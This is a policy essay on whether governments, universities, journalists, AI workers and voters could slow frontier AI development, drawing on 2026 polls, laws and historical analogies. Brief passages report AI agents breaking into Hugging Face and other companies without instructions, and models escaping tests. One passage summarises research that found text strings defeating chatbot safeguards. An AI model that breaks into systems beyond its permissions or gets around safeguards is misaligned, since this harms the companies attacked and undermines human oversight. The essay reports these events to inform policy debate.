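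| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No approval needed | Risk reporting | Published report | None |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Company's own controls | Company's own controls | Company's own controls | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Not passed | Audits of safety plans | Audits of safety plans | Disclosure beforehand | None described |
| Reworked FRONTIER Act | Being drafted | Incident reports | Audits of self-improvement | Incident reports | None reported |
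| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Risk assessment | Risk assessment, waiting period | Compulsory testing | All three |

No Western government can currently use these laws to make a frontier company train its models more slowly. The European Commission can delay or end a model's sale in Europe, and that threat might persuade a company to spend more time on safety. The American measures in force reveal some of what companies do but cannot stop it. Federal testing remains voluntary, although Amodei argued in June that Trump's executive order on AI should make it compulsory, according to Axios.

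China's government has more direct control over its companies. Since 2023 it has required developers of public AI services that can influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register. The rules exempt research that companies do not offer to the public, so they govern release more than development. The government could probably order a Chinese laboratory to stop training without a new law, but the steady flow of Chinese models in 2026 suggests it was not trying to slow the field.

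The United States has one strong means of restraining AI developers, and it applies to foreign ones. It can refuse licences to export advanced chips, but it has done so inconsistently. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had been shipped and Nvidia later halted sales of its H200 chip to China. In November the department began to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries, and members of both parties wanted to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. Such controls would not cause an American slowdown, but they might make one easier to accept by reducing the chance that China would catch up.

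The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the chances of a stronger federal law on AI. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their vote. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A law that could slow development would therefore need some Republican support and probably the signature of the president, who has so far preferred to let the companies regulate themselves.

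## Whether universities, the press, AI workers and the public can be mobilised

A federal law that slows AI development would need votes from politicians who do not yet support one. Academics, journalists, AI workers and voters could pressure those politicians, or pressure the companies directly. None of these groups can stop a training run alone, except perhaps the workers who carry it out.

### Universities without frontier models

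Universities could check companies' claims, train outside assessors, and offer judgements from people who do not profit from the answer. But they can no longer build the strongest models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from about 60% a year earlier. The change came sooner among the largest models, where industry's share rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023).

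Computing power explains much of this. In March 2024 the Washington Post reported that Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 advanced chips, while Meta planned to buy 350,000. Researchers have moved to the companies that have the chips. Ahmed and colleagues found that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Senior academics have moved too. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan made their names as professors at Berkeley, and Jasjeet Sekhon was a professor at Yale. All three are among the leading signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from AI company employees, which they signed as executives of Meta, Google and Google DeepMind.

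Many academics who stay at universities have financial ties to the industry. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science departments at four leading North American universities. More than half of the professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. This gives the public a reason to ask whether the money changed anyone's findings, though the study does not show that it did. A university that campaigned against the president's AI policy might also put its government funding at risk. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard during a dispute over how the university was run.

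Some safety research is cheap enough for universities to do. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used small open models to find strings of text that defeated the models' safeguards, then showed that the same strings often worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots. Academics can also bring evidence together. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition, in January 2025, drew on about 100 experts. The report gives governments a common account of the risks but recommends no particular policy.

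Training assessors through doctorates usually takes about five years, by which time an intelligence explosion might be over, so short courses for working engineers and auditors would help more. Assessors also need access to AI companies' systems. Anthropic agreed in November to give staff of the evaluator METR "employee-like access" to its systems, though not to its model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. University teams could do similar work if companies gave them access and let them publish.

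### The biologists' moratorium of 1974

Researchers once stopped some of their own work because they thought it might be dangerous. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee of eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues around the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

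Scientists appear to have complied for about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger. Riskier experiments would need stronger laboratory barriers and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside, and a few experiments would not go ahead. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar rules for everyone it funded. It began relaxing them within a few years, as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

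This is a useful answer to the worry that a halt would never end. The rules also resembled the capability thresholds that advocates of pacing want for AI, because safeguards became stricter as the danger rose.

But the biologists had an easier task. They competed for discoveries and prizes, but hardly any had investors or products. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened only in 1976. A single public funder could withhold money from people who broke the rules, and a few months' delay did not threaten any laboratory's survival. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should agree on rules with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. By that standard, academics lost their chance to lead a moratorium on frontier AI some years ago, since the largest training runs would continue even if every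 university stopped its AI research.

The scientists also could not control what happened after they raised the alarm. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months.

### The employees' letter

Employees of AI companies are the people who could now do what the biologists did. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked only for the means to slow down later, although some reports called the letter a demand for a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks many people supported it because of this distinction, since they could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act.

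The letter eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki, the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, though OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's company xAI was conspicuously missing.

A count on 28 July, which took employee numbers from LinkedIn, put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% across the three. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later guessed that 8% to 10% of all frontier company employees had signed. The estimates probably differ because they count different people as frontier employees. Most staff did not sign by either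 estimate, but the most senior researchers were much more likely to.

The letter put little pressure on the companies. Several of the people who run them signed it. No signatory promised to stop work if the government did nothing, and the request went to an administration whose president opposes slowing down. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that its phrase "address emerging risks" could refer either to models that escape from tests today or to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and was needed to get so many signatures.

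The letter was more useful as a signal between rival companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Researchers at Anthropic now know that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta share at least some of their worries. If the companies are in a trust dilemma, this gives each of them a little more reason to expect restraint from the others.

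### Resignations and refusals

Refusing to work would put more pressure on a company than signing a letter, and it has precedents. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025 and announced a classified Pentagon contract in April 2026.

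This time its employees failed to stop the contract. More than 250 signed a petition, and the safety researcher Alex Turner sent Google DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). He announced his resignation in July. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had organised protests at the company, followed in October and concluded that petitions had not been enough. HR NEWS quotes her in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* as saying, "We should have gone on strike this year." She also thinks talk of rogue models distracts from the military decisions people are making now. Workers who object to their employers may therefore want different things from them.

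OpenAI's employees gave the strongest display of staff power in the AI industry so far. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. A planned sale of the employees' own shares was also at risk at the time. The episode shows that AI workers can overrule a board when nearly all of them act together, but not that they would do so to slow AI development.

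Jacob Coxon acted alone when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to reach superintelligence first. Tan's model of a race predicts this reasoning.

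Other researchers had left with similar warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for failures in Anthropic's alignment methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that present models pose little risk and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks said that many AI developers' staff "desperately want to slow down", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

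These statements are good evidence that the fear inside the companies is sincere, since a company preparing to sell shares gains little from an employee who predicts human extinction. They are weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. The resignation did not slow anything. Amodei published his first essay on pacing later that week, but he gave other reasons for it.

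An AI worker who is worried about the technology can stay and help to build it, or resign, which means losing influence inside the company and perhaps leaving the work to a less worried colleague. Refusing together would avoid part of this dilemma, but employees would first have to find out who else was willing, and companies can make such conversations risky.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in October. Hindustan Times reports that the company's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns, but the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

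Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July break-in, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that employees can only guess what is allowed if conduct that is normal one month can get them dismissed the next.

Contracts can also keep people quiet. Google DeepMind researchers asked in November to be released from non-disclosure agreements so they could discuss AI's risks publicly, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

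### What journalists can expose

Reporting has already loosened one such restraint. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised the next day. Within a week, and without any regulator's involvement, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and began releasing former employees from the promise.

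In 2026 Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that this kind of exposure has achieved a lot for the effort put into it, because many people at the companies want to do the right thing and managers fear that staff who lose faith in them will leave. He wants more of it because events may move too fast for legislation. Exposure works best on a specific act that embarrasses a company and is easy to reverse, and it is less likely to make a company give up months of progress.

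Ordinary coverage is less probing. In a 2018 study, the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that nearly 60% of 760 British news articles about AI were about industry products or announcements. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, compares nearly 6,000 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, media attention rose tenfold, and articles associated AI more closely with danger and quoted more experts and politicians.

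Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Their experiments, published in 2025, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The results are evidence against some critics' fear that stories about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, so journalists do not have to choose between the two subjects.

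Journalists have to choose how to spend their time, and there are fewer of them at American newspapers, where newsroom staff fell from about 71,000 in 2008 to 31,000 in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. Investigating an AI company requires technical knowledge and sources who may lose their jobs for talking. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, pays for reporters to work on AI at established outlets. This eases the shortage, but some of the center's donors worry about catastrophic risk, which raises the same question about funding that universities face.

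Many publishers also have contracts with the companies they cover. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The Associated Press, the Financial Times and The Washington Post also have agreements with OpenAI. The New York Times has an opposing interest because it sued the company in 2023. So far the Journal has still published reporting on OpenAI, including the first report of how the company searched its researchers' phones, but readers cannot know which stories editors decide not to pursue.

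### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The table compares four polls. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports the oldest, from December 2025. The others come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and AP-NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

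| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Carefully 80%, rapidly 20% (rounded) |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
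| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 US adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The Pew and AP-NORC figures suggest that the break-in and the chief executives' warnings changed few minds about the speed of AI development. The comparison is rough because Pew recorded many people as unsure and AP-NORC recorded hardly any. The concern crosses party lines, with about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thinking AI was developing too fast.

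CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most preferred to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. Slowing down is close to what Amodei proposes. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down as well or the American lead is large enough to slow down and stay ahead.

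Answers also depend on what pollsters ask about. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that policy, but Roussel and colleagues note that an independent Reuters/Ipsos poll had a similar result. People can oppose superintelligence and still want ordinary AI to improve, so this result is consistent with the one from CBS News.

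The public agrees much less about who should be in charge. Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. When Annenberg offered only two choices in early spring, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% chose the states, and a third were unsure. AP-NORC found that about four in ten adults trust neither party on AI. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. A politician who wants to slow AI down therefore has public support but little guidance on how to do it.

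Most people also worry more about other things than extinction. In an October Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. One third saw a high risk of human extinction, which is still a large number of people, but a campaign aimed only at them would leave out most of its possible supporters.

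### How far AI decides votes

AI affected how people voted in November 2026 mainly through data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, including a ban on new ones in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine.

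Other issues mattered more. In its own exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that voters most often chose the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy, and about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor. Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but so did most people who disliked the president, and they were often the same people. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) found that the link between opposing data centres and voting for Democrats remained after allowing for party, ideology and background. Its evidence is an August survey of 1,000 adults, which shows correlation but not causation.

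Most opponents were not objecting to superintelligence either. When the same researchers asked people to explain their views on data centres, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% local quality of life and 10% electricity and water costs. Only 13% said they distrusted AI or its industry. Annenberg's figures fit this pattern. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% to 61% in four months, among mostly the same people, while the share who wanted more regulation of AI barely changed.

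A ban on data centres could slow AI a little by making computing power scarcer, but it is a poor tool for pacing. It restricts chips that serve hospitals as much as chips that train frontier models. Companies can also build in another state or country, and they keep the chips they already have. Fist and colleagues hoped a carefully designed slowdown would prevent this kind of broad restriction.

The election still changed which positions politicians think are safe to take. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres, and lost anyway. The political fund Leading the Future had started in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors, including Brockman of OpenAI, but voters still rejected several industry-backed candidates. Stigler expected the public to be poorly organised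 against an industry, but data centres gave people something nearby to organise against, which a training run in an existing building does not.

### Whether an incident will force action

Some people expect a serious accident to achieve what letters and polls have not. Coxon wrote that "warning shots" like the July break-in had made agreements between American companies more likely, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. There is some evidence for this, since the break-in led OpenAI to pause some of its work and helped persuade the heads of two rival companies to ask for limits. But Congress passed no law on frontier AI in the following four months.

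Accidents have led to laws quickly when somebody had already written a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the American drug industry in 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his bill was close to failure. That July the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a federal official, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress passed the bill within three months. Thalidomide was unsafe, but the law's best-known rule required companies to prove that their drugs worked, because lawmakers in a hurry used the bill Kefauver already had ready.

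If an AI disaster happened in 2027, the bill closest to ready might be the FRONTIER Act, which requires disclosure and audits but does not limit the speed of AI development. Advocates of pacing who expect an accident to help their cause would therefore need to draft a stronger bill beforehand. The July letter likewise argues that technical tools need to be prepared in advance.

The opposing worry is that alarm without understanding makes things worse. A government that hardly thinks about superintelligence might still slow AI development to protect jobs, children or electricity supplies, and one that fully shared MIRI's fears would want to stop it. The most dangerous government may be one between these two, whose officials see how powerful AI could become but not how easily they could lose control of it, and so decide that their country must have it first.

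Something similar happened with missiles. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy promised during his presidential campaign to close the gap. In September 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The response to an accident or attack would depend heavily on whom people blamed. If terrorists used an AI model to make a weapon, officials might demand stronger AI to catch them. If a Chinese model did the damage, they might try to move faster than China. The July attack was unusually likely to encourage restraint because American AI agents had attacked an American company without instructions, so there was no foreign enemy to blame. Yet two months later Trump called fear of AI a hoax. A worse accident might change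 his mind, but nobody can plan on one that would persuade a president and still be recoverable.

### When concern became a binding agreement

Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Americans bought fewer sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of those that contained CFCs. An international agreement took much longer. In May 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later tightened the protocol to ban CFCs almost completely, and every UN member has joined it.

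Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Governments can therefore agree to limits while experts are still unsure, if waiting looks more dangerous than acting. But conditions were favourable. No country expected CFCs to give it a military advantage. A few companies made most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. It backed international limits in 1986, partly because a rule for everyone would stop competitors from undercutting it. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so they had little to gain by refusing.

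The campaign to freeze nuclear weapons had far more public support but produced no freeze treaty. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying new nuclear weapons, under an agreement that each could verify. In June 1982 up to a million people marched to Central Park in New York. That November voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot, a result much like that of the data centre measures in 2026. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting it in May 1983, but the Senate rejected it. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze throughout, and in 1984 he won 49 states against an opponent who supported it.

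Many voters wanted the freeze but did not choose a president because of it. They also distrusted the Soviet Union, and Reagan could argue that a freeze would leave the Soviets ahead in Europe. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that went further than a freeze in one respect, by eliminating a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves. It probably made arms control more attractive to Reagan, but the treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader who wanted a deal.

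Few companies can build frontier AI, and two of the largest, like DuPont before the Montreal Protocol, now want rules that would bind their competitors too. Montreal also had the advantage of substitutes, but no substitute offers everything that AI developers and their governments hope to get from superintelligence. In most other ways, the politics of AI are closer to those of the nuclear freeze, with broad support that few people vote on, a president who is opposed, and a rival country that many Americans do not trust. The missile treaty came five years after the Central Park march, while AI could be doing months-long research projects by itself in less than two years if the tentative extrapolations that Chan and colleagues cite are right.
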